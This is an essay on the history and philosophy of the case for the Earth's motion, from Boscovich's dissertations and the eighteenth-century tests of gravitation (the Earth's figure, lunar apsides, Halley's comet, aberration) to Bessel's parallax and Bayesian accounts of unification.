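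Boscovich's third dissertation was a serious piece of astronomy about Bradley's aberration of starlight, a yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions that comes three months later than parallax would. In one of the cases he considered, the Earth stands still, the stars circle with the Sun, and their light takes three months to reach us. We would then see each star where it had been three months earlier, which would produce a shift with the timing Bradley observed. Boscovich concluded that the results depend on the hypotheses.

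In another dissertation of 1742, Boscovich called Newton's theory probably the best available but still inadequate, because it did not explain how gravity acts at a distance or why the stars do not fall together. His students had to learn Newton's physics to argue against it, and Krajnović reports that several historians think Boscovich chose such subjects for this reason. If so, the official conclusions of these dissertations are as poor a guide to what was taught in Rome as the statutes are for Oxford.

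From 1746 Boscovich had a way round the ban. He supposed that the Sun, the planets and all the stars lie in one enormous space, and that this space performs every motion of the Earth within it exactly in reverse, so that the Earth stays still. Nobody inside the space could detect its motion, so astronomers could go on calculating with a moving Earth. Newton's unpublished Proposition 43 cancels only the Earth's yearly acceleration. Boscovich's moving space cancels the daily spin as well, but this requires bodies to obey the laws of motion relative to that space.

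Boscovich admitted that he had invented the device to keep the Earth at rest. With it, he could leave theologians to decide whether the great space moves, and work on Newtonian astronomy, including the mutual attraction of Jupiter and Saturn. He had more freedom in verse because the ban did not cover poetry. In an epigram he published in 1756, he placed the Earth between Venus and Mars.

In 1757 the Church withdrew its general ban on books that taught the Earth's motion, and the Index of Prohibited Books printed in 1758 no longer included it. Galileo's *Dialogue* and a few other named works stayed on the list until 1835. Boscovich later told readers of a reprint to bear in mind when and where he had first published his dissertation. In a short astronomy textbook of 1775, he finally compared the systems of Tycho and Copernicus openly. He wrote that both explain all the appearances equally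 well and that Galileo's astronomical arguments fail to decide between them. But he argued that the way light travels and the physical causes of motion "necessarily imply" that the Earth moves, unless one accepts his own hypothesis of a moving space, which he now called infinitely improbable.

Krajnović concludes that Boscovich was persuaded by a working physical theory and the lack of any consistent theory for a resting Earth. Stellar parallax cannot have persuaded him, since nobody had measured it. His clearest statement dates from 18 years after the ban ended, and some historians have doubted how firmly he supported Copernicus before then. But his work from the late 1740s fits Krajnović's account, and the reason he gave in 1775 is close to Newton's own.

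### How much the *Principia* explains by 1700

Gravitation helped persuade Boscovich that the Earth moves, but he was not born until 1711. None of the readers described above changed from Tycho's system to Copernicus's because of the *Principia* before 1700. Huygens, Leibniz, Gregory and Malebranche's circle already accepted Copernicus's system, and Cassini, the most eminent Tychonist, does not seem to have changed his mind. These well-known men are a small sample, and less famous readers may have been persuaded without leaving a record. Still, if the book had been the main reason people adopted Copernicus's system, we would expect at least a few converts among its most careful readers.

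Usually, however, students moved from one Sun-centred physical theory to another, as they did in Scotland. Descartes' physics spread through the Scottish universities after the middle of the seventeenth century, and all of them had begun teaching Newton's ideas before 1700. If Hooke was right about opinion in London in 1674, even fewer people in England still had to be persuaded that the Sun was at the centre.

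In 1700 a professor at Oxford would have said that the planets go round the Sun because matter attracts matter, and a member of Malebranche's circle in Paris that a fluid carries them. Leibniz, in Hanover, combined a fluid with an inverse-square pull. These theories contradicted one another, so the general agreement on a Sun-centred system cannot have come from any one of them. Their supporters shared two beliefs older than the *Principia*: that the heavens obey the same kind of physics as things on Earth, and that a large central Sun fits such a physics better than a Sun that drags five planets round a small Earth.

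Newton still strengthened the case for a Sun-centred system, even for people who rejected universal attraction. Anyone who accepted the second claim could use the shorter argument from the orbit of Venus, which does not need the third law. When Descartes' vortices later lost their supporters in France, gravitation could replace them as the physical explanation for the system. Without it, the failure of Descartes' physics might have reopened the question of whether the Sun was at the centre.

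Institutions also shaped what people believed. Gregory and Keill held the Oxford chair of astronomy for most of the period from 1691 to 1721, and Halley took the chair of geometry in 1703. Newton had supported Gregory's appointment, and the historian Philip Beeley sees Oxford's Newtonians as a circle that Newton controlled through patronage. Ashman finds little evidence that patronage formed Gregory's opinions, and points out that Gregory began a commentary on the *Principia* soon after reading it. Both may be right, since patronage can decide who teaches without changing what they think.

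In Rome, censorship kept a resting Earth in the official teaching for at least half a century after the *Principia* appeared, so the number of Tychonists in Catholic countries is a poor measure of what astronomers there believed. Textbooks introduced some students to the moving Earth long before they could have followed Newton's proof of it. Keill presented the Sun-centred system in the third of his thirty astronomy lectures, so an undergraduate who learned from his book in the 1730s met it near the start of the course.

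## 1713–1838: Tests of gravitation before a parallax was measured

Few students who learned from Keill that the Earth moves could have checked the theory of gravitation behind that claim. Newton had inferred the inverse-square law from the motions of the planets and moons, so its agreement with those motions was only modest evidence for it. Better evidence had to come from effects he had not used to find the law. Between the 1730s and the 1780s, mathematicians and surveyors worked out several such effects, none of which depended on stellar parallax.

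### The shape of the Earth

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the shape of the Earth and the change of gravity with latitude are the only two results in the *Principia* that depend on attraction between all particles of matter, not just between whole planets. This is why Huygens's figure for the Earth's flattening differed from Newton's.

Newton imagined two canals of water, one running from the pole to the Earth's centre and the other from the equator, as Nauenberg describes. He reasoned as follows:

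1. The water is at rest, so the two canals must press equally at the centre.
2. The Earth's spin makes the water in the equatorial canal lighter by one part in 289, so that canal must be longer.
3. A bulge at the equator also changes the Earth's own pull on the water. If the equatorial canal were longer by one part in 100, its water would be heavier by four parts in 505, leaving the spin aside.
4. The spin has to cancel this extra weight, but it takes away only one part in 289. By proportion, the equatorial canal is longer by (1/100) × (1/289) ÷ (4/505), or one part in 229.

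Huygens left out the third step and assumed that gravity pulls towards the centre with the same strength at every depth. The effect of the spin grows from nothing at the centre to one part in 289 at the surface, so it averages half that, or one part in 578.

French surveyors had a third answer. Papadopoulos (2022), in *Clairaut, Euler and the figure of the Earth*, relates that Jacques Cassini, son of the Tychonist astronomer, told the Academy of Sciences in 1718 that the Earth is longest from pole to pole. His evidence was the length of a degree of latitude. A flattened Earth curves more gently near the poles, so a traveller there must go farther to change latitude by one degree. Cassini found 57,097 toises per degree south of Paris and 56,960 north of it, which suggested the opposite shape. (A toise is 1.95 metres.)

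France was too small for this test. By Newton's figure, the northern degrees should have been only about 55 toises longer, and an error of three or four seconds of arc in the latitudes would hide the difference. The Academy therefore sent one party to Peru in 1735 and another, led by Maupertuis, to Lapland in 1736.

| | Latitude | Length of one degree in toises |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | 1½° south | 56,753 |
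| Near Paris | 49° north | 57,060 |
| Lapland | 66° north | 57,438 |

Degrees of latitude grow longer towards the pole, so Cassini was wrong. Voltaire congratulated Maupertuis on confirming, in tedious places, what Newton knew without leaving home. Comparing the measurements from Lapland and Peru gives a flattening of about one part in 210, close to Newton's figure and far from Huygens's.

Some of this agreement was luck, because the Lapland party had made its degree more than 200 toises too long. The modern value for the flattening is one part in 298, between Newton's prediction and Huygens's. Newton had assumed that the Earth is equally dense throughout. If all its matter were at the centre, the bulge would exert no pull and Huygens's figure would be right. The real Earth is denser towards the middle, so its flattening lies between these extremes.

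Alexis-Claude Clairaut, a mathematician who had gone to Lapland, dealt with the Earth's uneven density in 1743. According to Whewell, he connected the Earth's flattening with the excess of gravity at the poles, so that when one is smaller the other is larger. In modern form, the two fractions add up to 5/2 × 1/289, or about one part in 116. Surveyors can measure the flattening, and a pendulum can measure the excess of gravity. The modern values, 1/298 and 1/189, add up to the predicted total. This was a better test than Newton's single number because it did not require knowing the density of the Earth's interior.

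The Sun and Moon pull unevenly on the bulge, which makes the Earth's axis slowly change direction, completing a circle in about 26,000 years. Newton had identified the cause but made mistakes in the calculation. Jean le Rond d'Alembert, another French mathematician, calculated the motion correctly in 1749. By then Bradley had discovered a small nodding of the axis, from which d'Alembert could find the strength of the Moon's pull.

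These results supported the idea that all parts of matter attract each other. They were not direct evidence of the Earth's yearly motion, since the flattening comes from its daily spin.

### The Moon's orbital axis

The long axis of the Moon's orbit turns by about three degrees per circuit, and Newton never fully explained this motion by the Sun's pull. When he calculated the effect from the Sun's average pull along the line between the Earth and the Moon, he got about half the observed motion. Nauenberg notes that Newton was vague about the gap in the first two editions of the Principia and admitted it only in 1726, when he remarked that the real motion is "about twice as swift".

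He could not close the gap by adjusting a mass or a distance, because the strength of the Sun's disturbance relative to the Earth's pull depends almost entirely on the lengths of the month and the year, which astronomers knew very accurately.

In the 1740s Clairaut, d'Alembert and the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler worked on the problem using Leibniz's form of the calculus, and all three again found about half. Euler concluded that the forces in the heavens do not follow Newton's law exactly. Clairaut said the same at a public meeting of the Academy in Paris on 15 November 1747. *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion* (Bodenmann, 2010) describes the uproar that followed.

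Clairaut proposed to keep the inverse-square force and add a second one that matters only at short range. As an example he gave a law with two terms, one divided by the square of the distance and the other by the "square square", or fourth power, in the translation that *The first-order orbital equation* (2025) prints. (Bodenmann gives the second term as an inverse cube, which Clairaut examined elsewhere in the same memoir.) In symbols, at distance *r*,

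force ∝ 1/r² + k/r⁴.

The second term has to be about 1/240 of the first at the Moon's distance to supply the missing degree and a half per circuit. At the Sun's distance, 389 times as far, it shrinks to one part in 36 million, so the Earth's orbit would hardly change. But at the Earth's surface, 60 times nearer than the Moon, it would be 15 times as large as the first term. Newton's comparison of the Moon with a falling stone, which worked to within three per cent, would then fail by a factor of 16. Clairaut said that infinitely many other laws were possible, and one of them might have avoided this, but it would have had to be rather contrived.

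The naturalist Buffon objected to the added term on metaphysical grounds, insisting that the law must have a single term. Euler thought the added term would disturb Mercury too much. But if *k* is the same for every body, the term would turn Mercury's orbit by only about 100 seconds of arc per century, which astronomers could hardly have detected at the time. D'Alembert preferred to leave the law alone and suggested that a magnetic force also acted on the Moon.

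On 17 May 1749 Clairaut told the Academy that he had been wrong and that the inverse-square law was sufficient. He had found that some small terms he had left out of his calculation were not small. A formula from later lunar theory shows what had happened. If *m* is the ratio of the month to the year, 0.0748, the axis turns in each circuit of the Moon by

360° × (¾m² + (225/32)m³ + (4071/128)m⁴ + …).

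| Terms included | Motion per circuit |
|---|---|
| First | 1.51° |
| First two | 2.57° |
| First three | 2.93° |
| First four | 3.04° |
| Observed | 3.04° |

The second term is 70 per cent of the first. Each term contains one more factor of 0.0748 than the last, which would normally make the second a small correction, but its coefficient is more than nine times as large as the first term's. Three mathematicians had stopped too early because they all expected the later terms to be small, so their agreement was weaker evidence against Newton than it had seemed.

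Clairaut delayed publishing his method. He had left sealed accounts in London and Paris so that nobody could claim to have corrected him, and he told Euler almost nothing. Euler then persuaded the academy in St Petersburg to offer a prize on whether Newton's theory accounts for the Moon's motion. As a judge, he could read Clairaut's entry, and he spent March 1751 checking it. He later told Clairaut that only his discovery had given the inverse-square law a solid basis. Merz (1906) writes that from 1749 Newton's theory "reigned supreme".

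For eighteen months, gravitation was in danger of failing a test. It predicted a definite value that was wrong by a factor of two, and two of the three people best able to judge were ready to change the law. They would have had to change it if the neglected terms had been as small as everyone expected.

The case for a moving Earth was in much less danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Clairaut wanted to add to Newton's law rather than discard it, as Newton's fourth rule of reasoning allows. His success would not have supported Tycho's system, because the extra term would have been negligible between the Sun and the planets, and Newton's theorem about the centre of mass holds however the force varies with distance.

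Clairaut's retraction also made gravitation harder to refute. Euler soon wrote of Jupiter and Saturn that when calculation and observation disagreed, one should doubt the calculation rather than the theory. That was a reasonable lesson to draw from the Moon, but if astronomers always blamed the calculation, no observation could count against the theory.

### Halley's comet

In 1705 Halley published orbits for two dozen comets and noticed that those of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed nearly the same path. He thought they were a single comet and expected it to return around the end of 1758. The two intervals between these appearances differed by about fifteen months, which he attributed to the pull of Jupiter.

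Clairaut calculated the delay with the astronomer Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, who computed astronomical tables. They calculated the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn on the comet step by step along its whole path. In November 1758 Clairaut announced that Jupiter would make this circuit 518 days longer than the last, and Saturn another 100. He therefore expected the comet to pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. Johann Georg Palitzsch, a farmer in Saxony, sighted it on 25 December 1758, and it passed closest to the Sun on 13 March 1759.

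Anyone who believed Halley's identification of the comet could have predicted its return in the late 1750s by counting years, without any theory of forces. The real test of gravitation was predicting how late the comet would be. If it had repeated its last interval, it would have passed the Sun in August 1757. Clairaut predicted a delay of 618 days and the actual delay was 586, so his error was about five per cent.

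At its farthest, Halley's comet is 35 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, well beyond Saturn, so the Sun's inverse-square pull had to hold there too. The comet also goes round the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets, and a fluid dense enough to carry the planets would have slowed it or turned it back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this kind of argument, based on the comets in Newton's first edition, had already convinced Huygens that no vortex carries the planets. By 1759 few French astronomers still defended vortices, so the comet's return mostly confirmed what they already believed. The return was also compatible with Tycho's system, since his followers could let a comet circle the Sun as the planets do.

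### Jupiter and Saturn

Halley compared old observations of Jupiter and Saturn with recent ones and found that Jupiter seemed to have sped up over the centuries while Saturn had seemed to slow down. If this continued indefinitely, Jupiter would move towards the Sun and Saturn would drift away. Newton attributed the changes to the pull of the two planets on each other. In his second edition he expected the main effect to repeat each time Jupiter overtakes Saturn, about every 20 years, but by the early 1720s astronomers could see that the effect was much slower.

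In 1748, the Academy in Paris offered a prize for an explanation. Euler won it without solving the problem, and Clairaut told him that the question ought to be set again. According to *A Cassini pamphlet against Delambre on lunar libration and other issues* (2025), Euler had suspected that the inverse-square law breaks down at large distances, while Clairaut had looked for a fault at small distances.

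Pierre-Simon Laplace found the cause in 1785. Five circuits of Jupiter take 21,663 days and two circuits of Saturn take 21,519, so every 59 years the planets come back to almost the same arrangement. Most of their pulls on each other average out, but a small part repeats in the same direction each time and builds up for centuries. Because the match is not exact, the arrangement slowly shifts, and the effect reverses after about 440 years and completes a full cycle in nearly 900. At its greatest, the effect moves Saturn 49 minutes of arc, more than one and a half times the Moon's width, and Jupiter about 20 minutes from where steady motion would put them.

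The ratio of these two figures is also evidence. When Jupiter is ahead of its place, Saturn is behind, and Saturn's displacement is about 2.5 times as large. If the planets pull on each other equally, this ratio should be Jupiter's mass divided by Saturn's, multiplied by the square root of the ratio of Jupiter's distance from the Sun to Saturn's. With modern values, the predicted ratio is 3.34 × 0.739, or 2.47.

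Cotes had asked in 1713 how Newton knew that an attracting body is itself attracted. Here astronomers could watch two bodies respond to each other in the proportion that the third law requires. A determined sceptic could still treat the Sun as an exception, since these observations did not show the Sun responding. But Newton's argument for the Earth's motion depended on mutual attraction between bodies in the sky, and by the 1780s astronomers had observed an example of it.

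In *Theory, Evidence, Data*, Stan, Smeenk and Schliesser summarise George Smith's view that discrepancies like this one were the true test of Newton's theory. Calculated and observed positions rarely agreed completely. Astronomers looked for a physical source of each difference, then checked whether including it brought the calculation closer to observation. This test is severe only if astronomers can fail to find a source, as they did for more than sixty years with Jupiter and Saturn.

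### Bradley's aberration

Bradley found the first direct sign of the Earth's yearly motion while looking for stellar parallax. In *A Letter from the Reverend Mr. James Bradley Savilian Professor of Astronomy*, he describes how he and Samuel Molyneux, a wealthy amateur, tried to confirm Hooke's parallax with a much better telescope fixed at Molyneux's house in Kew. They began observing Gamma Draconis in December 1725, when parallax should hardly have moved it. Within a fortnight it had shifted south, the opposite direction from the shift parallax would cause. By March it was 20 seconds of arc south of its December position, and by September it was 39 seconds north of its March position.

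They suspected the instrument, then a wobble of the Earth's axis. Bradley ruled out the wobble because another star, on the opposite side of the pole, moved only half as much as a wobble would have made it move. In 1727 he set up his own telescope, which could reach more stars, and worked out the rule their movements followed before he had any idea of the cause. MacTutor repeats the story that he saw the answer on a boat on the Thames, when the vane on the mast shifted each time the boat turned, although the wind had not changed.

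While light travels down a telescope, the telescope moves with the Earth. In the time light takes to go 10 metres, the Earth moves about a millimetre along its orbit. An observer must tilt a 10-metre tube forward by a millimetre, or about 20 seconds of arc, to keep the light in the middle. As the Earth's direction of travel turns through the year, the tilt turns with it, and the star seems to trace a small loop. This effect, the aberration of light, depends on the Earth's speed and not on the star's distance, so it is the same size for bright and faint stars.

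The Royal Society heard Bradley's letter in January 1729. He presented his result chiefly as a measurement of the speed of light. He calculated from an angle of a little over 20 seconds of arc that light takes 8 minutes 13 seconds to reach us from the Sun, between earlier estimates of 7 and 11 minutes. The modern figure is 8 minutes 19 seconds. He also concluded that the yearly parallax of Gamma Draconis was probably less than one second of arc, counting the full swing as Hooke had done, which would put the star more than 400,000 times as far away as the Sun.

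He conceded that because he had found no parallax, "the Anti-Copernicans have still room on that Account" to object. They could also reject his explanation by denying that the Earth moves or that light takes time to travel. He called both claims postulates and did not expect most astronomers of his day to dispute them.

In a later version that he left unpublished, Bradley challenged the anti-Copernicans to explain aberration with the Earth at rest. Astronomers widely came to count aberration as evidence that the Earth moves. It was good evidence against Tycho's own system, and Boscovich could keep the Earth at rest only by making the stars circle with the Sun. But most of Bradley's readers already believed that the Earth moves, and astronomers first used aberration to correct star positions and time the passage of light.

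### Bessel's parallax

More than a century later, Bessel measured the shift that Hooke had wanted to find. He chose 61 Cygni, a faint double star, because it moves unusually fast across the sky and is therefore probably close. Over a year, he compared its position with those of two fainter stars beside it, about a hundred times for each, instead of measuring its height above the horizon. Reid and Menten have repeated his calculation and get almost exactly his answer, 0.314 seconds of arc. That makes 61 Cygni about 657,000 times as far away as the Sun, the same order of magnitude as the distance Newton had guessed for bright stars from their light.

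The two comparison stars gave different values for the parallax, 0.369 and 0.260 seconds of arc. The astronomer John Herschel worried that changes in temperature had affected the instrument, and Reid and Menten find signs of this in the data.

Astronomers had good reason to doubt any new parallax. Dreyer and Sampson (1923) recall in *Parallax* that the subject had long been "plagued with will-o'-the-wisp parallaxes", which came from the seasons or the instrument rather than the star. When Thomas Henderson announced a parallax of about one second for Alpha Centauri in January 1839, his colleagues waited for new observations from the Cape of Good Hope before believing it. The Royal Astronomical Society gave Bessel its gold medal in 1841 because his measurements left no such doubt.

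The doubts that Dreyer and Sampson report are about instruments and the distances of particular stars, not about whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Reid and Menten say that Bessel's result directly validated the Earth's motion, but Bessel titled his paper "Determination of the distance to the 61st star in Cygnus", and astronomers used his result as a distance measurement.

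## Since 1840: Why a unifying theory could outweigh a missing observation

By the time Bessel published his parallax in 1838, astronomers had treated the Earth's motion as a fact for several generations. Philosophers have since tried to explain why that confidence was reasonable. Many agreements between seemingly unrelated facts supported a moving Earth, despite the missing shift of the stars. Anyone who thinks these agreements rightly outweighed the missing shift has to explain why agreement is evidence at all, and roughly how strong it is.

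### Facts the theory was not made to explain

In 1840, William Whewell held that a theory gains the most support when a law inferred from one kind of fact also explains facts of a different kind. He called this *consilience*, a "jumping together" of separate inferences. *Unification and Surprise* (Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, 2025) emphasises that Whewell also wanted the agreement to be "unforeseen and uncontemplated". It is no great achievement for a theory to fit two sets of facts if it was built to fit both.

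Gravitation was Whewell's best-known example, but he chose a weak instance. He was impressed that the inverse-square force, which explained the harmonic rule, also explained Kepler's ellipses and the area law. But Newton had already used the area law to find the direction of the force, and any force that points to the Sun produces equal areas, whatever its strength. The flattening of the Earth, the precession of its axis and the tides are better examples, because Newton had used none of them to find the law.

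Most of these facts bear on the Earth's yearly motion only through the theory. Universal gravitation, with the masses Newton calculated, implies that the Earth goes round the Sun unless some outside force holds it still. A statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so an astronomer who was 90 per cent sure of gravitation and the absence of such a force had to be at least 90 per cent sure that the Earth moves. Finding that a pendulum swings more slowly near the equator could raise the astronomer's confidence in both the theory and the Earth's motion. Tycho's system made no predictions about pendulums or tides, so observations of them could not support it.

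Whewell went too far when he concluded that no false theory could pass his test of consilience. Newton's theory passed it better than any other, but Einstein's general relativity replaced Newton's theory in the twentieth century. Consilience also provides no way to weigh the combined evidence from tides and pendulums against a missing parallax.

### One quantity, several measurements

Harper (2011) argues in *Isaac Newton's Scientific Method* that a theory should predict phenomena correctly and also allow the quantities it uses to explain them to be measured from those phenomena. On his account, measurements from different phenomena should agree. One such quantity is the power of distance in the law of gravity, which is exactly 2 for an inverse-square force. Newton's figures allow four measurements of it.

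| Phenomenon | Power of the distance |
|---|---|
| Periods and distances of Mercury and Saturn | 2.005 |
| Periods and distances of Ganymede and Callisto | 2.000 |
| The fall of a stone compared with the fall of the Moon | 2.001 |
| The turning of the Moon's orbit, before allowing for the Sun | 2.016 |

For the first row, Kepler's distances put Saturn 24.5 times as far from the Sun as Mercury, and Saturn takes 122.3 times as long to go round. The period therefore grows as the 1.5024 power of the distance. Since the acceleration is proportional to R/T², it weakens as the power 2 × 1.5024 − 1, or 2.005. There is no obvious reason for a stone in Paris and Saturn to give the same number unless one law covers both. The last row differs from the others, but Clairaut showed in 1749 that the Sun accounts for the whole excess. Until then, the three other measurements were a good reason to keep looking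 for a mistake in the calculation.

Harper applies the same idea to the choice between the two systems, which Newton decided by measuring masses. We can calculate the strength of the Sun's pull from each planet's orbit, and compare the results by working out how long a body at the Earth's distance would take to circle the Sun. With Kepler's distances, Mercury gives 364.1 days, Venus 364.6, Mars 365.2, Jupiter 365.7 and Saturn 366.9. The actual year is 365.3 days, in the middle of these five values. A Copernican would expect this match, because the year is a sixth measurement of the Sun's pull if the Earth orbits the Sun, but a Tychonist has to treat it as an accident.

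To get from the Sun's pull to its mass, Newton also needed the third law, for which he had few measurements that agreed with one another. Stan and colleagues report George Smith's view that there was ample evidence that gravity weakens with the square of the distance but weak evidence that it depends on the masses of both bodies. Émilie du Châtelet, who translated the *Principia* into French, noticed a related difficulty. In *the logical sequence of his Principles*, a study of her work, March argues that du Châtelet thought it harder to infer that the Sun is itself attracted than that the planets are.

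In her *Foundations of Physics* of 1740, Du Châtelet presented mutual attraction as an assumption and listed the facts that might confirm it, including the tides, Saturn's departures from its ellipse, the shape of the Earth, and the way lighter bodies circle heavier ones. This was the kind of argument that Whewell named a century later, and she used it to support the weakest step in Newton's reasoning.

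### Putting a number on a coincidence

The philosopher Wayne Myrvold proposed a measure of unification in 2003. Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, treats degrees of belief as probabilities and asks how evidence should change them. On his definition, a theory unifies two facts if, given the theory, learning one of them tells us more about the other than it otherwise would. For a theory *h* and facts e₁ and e₂, the amount that one fact tells us about the other is

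I(e₁, e₂ | h) = log₂ [ P(e₂ | e₁, h) / P(e₂ | h) ].

Here P(e₂ | h) is the probability of the second fact if the theory is true, and P(e₂ | e₁, h) is its probability once we have also learned the first. The logarithm gives the answer in bits, each bit being a doubling of the probability. The degree of unification is this amount minus the same amount calculated without assuming the theory. Myrvold shows that the support a theory gets from two facts together is the support from the first, plus the support from the second, plus the degree of unification. This follows from the ordinary rules of probability, without an added rule favouring simple or unified theories.

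In *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, Myrvold (2016) imagines two lists of ten coin tosses that both read HHHTTHTHHT. Either both lists report the same tosses of one fair coin, or each reports the tosses of a different fair coin. Each list alone has a probability of 1 in 1,024 under either hypothesis, so it favours neither. Given the first list, however, the second is certain if there was one coin, but still has a probability of 1 in 1,024 if there were two. The one-coin hypothesis therefore scores log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, and the two-coin hypothesis scores zero. If you had initially given the one-coin hypothesis a 1 in 100 chance, your odds would rise from 1 to 99 to 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91 per cent.

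Myrvold applies the measure to Copernicus and Ptolemy. Mars takes 1.88 years to go round the zodiac and turns back every 2.14 years. If the Earth and Mars both circle the Sun, either number fixes the other, because 1/(1 − 1/1.88) is 2.14. In the simplest form of Ptolemy's system, the two numbers are independent. But the calculation works equally well in Tycho's system, so Copernicus and Tycho tie on this point, as Myrvold remarks in a note. The kind of unification that Copernicus's early followers praised most was therefore no reason to prefer his system to Tycho's.

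The length of the year does distinguish gravitation from the Tychonic system. Let e₁ be the fact that the five planets obey the harmonic rule round the Sun, and e₂ the fact that the year fits the same rule. If the Earth circles the Sun, and the Sun attracts it as it attracts the planets, e₂ follows from e₁. Suppose a Tychonist who did not yet know the length of the year would have given it a 1 in 100 chance of fitting the rule. The fit then raises the odds in favour of gravitation a hundredfold, a gain of log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The 1 in 100 is only illustrative, but it is not extreme, since the rule, as fitted to the five planets, limits the year to a range less than one per cent wide.

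A Tychonist could build the match into his system by specifying that the Sun circles the Earth in exactly the time that the planets' rule requires. His system would then gain the same factor of 100. But adding this 1-in-100 condition would also give it a hundredth of the plain Tychonic system's starting probability. The gain would only offset that reduction, so the two versions would end up equally probable.

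The extra force in Newton's unpublished Proposition 43 is the extreme case. No observation can count against it, so no amount of unification can either. An astronomer can reject it only on the grounds that such a perfectly adjusted force was improbable from the start.

### What the missing parallax cost

An observer is certain to see no yearly shift if the Earth and the stars are at rest. If the Earth moves, the chance of seeing none is *q*, the share of plausible star distances that lie beyond the instrument's reach. By the same arithmetic, a failed search multiplies the odds of a moving Earth by *q*.

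Three hypothetical astronomers each start with odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, that the Earth moves, but they disagree about the stars. The figures are illustrative, and nobody in the seventeenth century wrote down such odds.

| Share of plausible distances beyond the instrument's reach | Odds after seeing no shift | Probability that the Earth moves |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 3.8 to 1 | 79 per cent |
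| 50 per cent | 2 to 1 | 67 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 0.2 to 1 | 17 per cent |

All three astronomers saw no parallax. That is weak evidence against the Copernican system for the astronomer who thinks the stars are probably very far away, but it almost rules the system out for the one who thinks they are near. Tycho was more like the second astronomer. His instruments could have shown the shift of any star closer than about 7,000 Earth–Sun distances, and he thought it absurd that the stars could be farther away than that. Newton had estimated from their light that the brightest stars are about 950,000 Earth–Sun distances away, so he had no reason to expect anyone to have seen a shift.

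As instruments improved, the missing shift became stronger evidence against the Earth's motion. Bradley could have detected a full swing of about one second of arc, which a star would show at some 400,000 times the Earth–Sun distance. Huygens had placed Sirius at less than 28,000 times that distance, where the swing would be about 15 seconds. In 1729, a reader who still believed in such distances had a better reason than Tycho to doubt that the Earth moved. Few astronomers did doubt it, partly because Bradley had discovered aberration and partly because so much other evidence for the Earth's motion had accumulated.

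The match between the year and the planets' rule multiplies the odds of a moving Earth by 100, and the missing parallax multiplies them by 0.05, even for an astronomer who thinks the stars are probably near. Even odds therefore become 5 to 1, or 83 per cent, in favour of a moving Earth. A Tychonist can dispute the factor of 100, but he has to bring it below 20 before the combined evidence favours a stationary Earth.

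Hooke had been ready to conclude that the stars were farther away if he found no parallax. The calculation shows that Copernicans could do this. But each time a better telescope failed to find parallax, they had to give up some of the distances they had thought possible, and the odds that their theory was right fell in proportion.

### Errors that became evidence

Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, thinks astronomers did much more with gravitation than check whether it fit a fixed list of facts, which is how the evidence has been treated so far. They took disagreements between calculation and observation, such as those for Jupiter and Saturn, as clues to something they had left out. When they thought they had found its physical source, they looked for another effect of that source to check that it was real. Then they added it to the calculation, and usually found a smaller disagreement to explain.

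Errors in the calculated path of Uranus led astronomers to Neptune in 1846, and they confirmed the planet's existence by seeing it through a telescope. Without such a check, the method would be circular, because astronomers could blame every error on an unseen body. By the end of the nineteenth century, calculated planetary positions were accurate to two or three seconds of arc, about a hundred times better than those calculated from Kepler's rules.

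This is probably the strongest evidence there has been for gravitation, but nearly all of it came too late to explain what astronomers believed in 1700. It better explains why they never had to abandon those beliefs. A small leftover effect shows up clearly only if the calculation already has the large ones right, and the largest is the pull of a massive Sun. According to Stan and colleagues, Smith accepts that scientists often adopt a theory on thin evidence, and holds that the best evidence comes from the research they then build on it.

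The method eventually exposed a fault in Newton's theory. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 seconds of arc per century more than the theory predicts from the known planets, and nobody found another body that could cause the difference. Einstein's theory accounted for it in 1915. Smith points out that the details astronomers had discovered with Newton's theory still held under Einstein's. Neptune still disturbs Uranus, and the Sun still has more than 300,000 times the mass of the Earth. Physicists could therefore give up Newton's law of gravitation without returning to Tycho's system.

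### Duhem's objection

Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem raised a logical difficulty that the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos later took up. Newton said he had deduced gravitation from the phenomena, including Kepler's area law and harmonic rule. But if gravitation is true, the planets disturb one another and neither rule holds exactly. True premises cannot lead by valid steps to a conclusion that contradicts them. On this view, Newton must have guessed his law and then tested it like any other hypothesis.

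The objection would succeed if Newton had used the rules as exact truths, but Smith replies that he did not. Newton wrote *quam proxime* ("very nearly") 139 times in the *Principia*. For each inference from the phenomena, he had shown that the conclusion holds very nearly if the premise does.

Jupiter shows how little the contradiction matters. Under universal gravitation, a planet's period depends slightly on its own mass, and Jupiter completes its orbit of nearly twelve years about two days sooner than the exact harmonic rule predicts. If we work out the force law from the true periods of Jupiter and the Earth, the force decreases with distance to the power of 1.9994 instead of 2. An error of one part in two thousand in the harmonic rule therefore leads to an even smaller error in the force law.

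Smith notes that Newton left Kepler's ellipses out of his premises because they fail this test. A body also moves in an ellipse under a force that points to the centre of the orbit and grows with distance. When an orbit is almost a circle, it is hard to tell from its shape alone whether the body is moving under that force or an inverse-square pull towards a focus.

Duhem also argued that any other law that fits the same observations equally well has an equal claim to our belief. Smith replies that the law of gravitation also specifies when the area law would hold exactly, which is when nothing acts on the planet and the Sun except each other. The other rules for locating a planet were about as accurate but had no such conditions attached. This is a good reason to take the area law more seriously than its rivals.

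Strictly, Newton had shown only that the force on the planets was very nearly inverse-square between the 1580s and the 1680s. He extended this to an exact and universal law using his rules of reasoning, which are a policy for research and not a proof, so his argument as a whole is not a deduction. But the approximate law is enough for the case against Tycho, because a correction of a fraction of a per cent could not move the centre of mass from the Sun to the Earth.

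### Success, taste and unknown rivals

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen grants that a theory can agree with every observation without being true, and holds that scientists need believe only what it implies about observable things. This is a reasonable attitude to gravity, whose cause Newton admitted he did not know, but it helps a Tychonist much less. The Earth's motion has an observable consequence, the apparent shift of the stars, so an astronomer who trusted Newton's theory only for its observable results should still have expected what Bessel measured. Van Fraassen would have to stay neutral only where no observation could ever decide, as with Proposition 43 when its force also carries the stars along.

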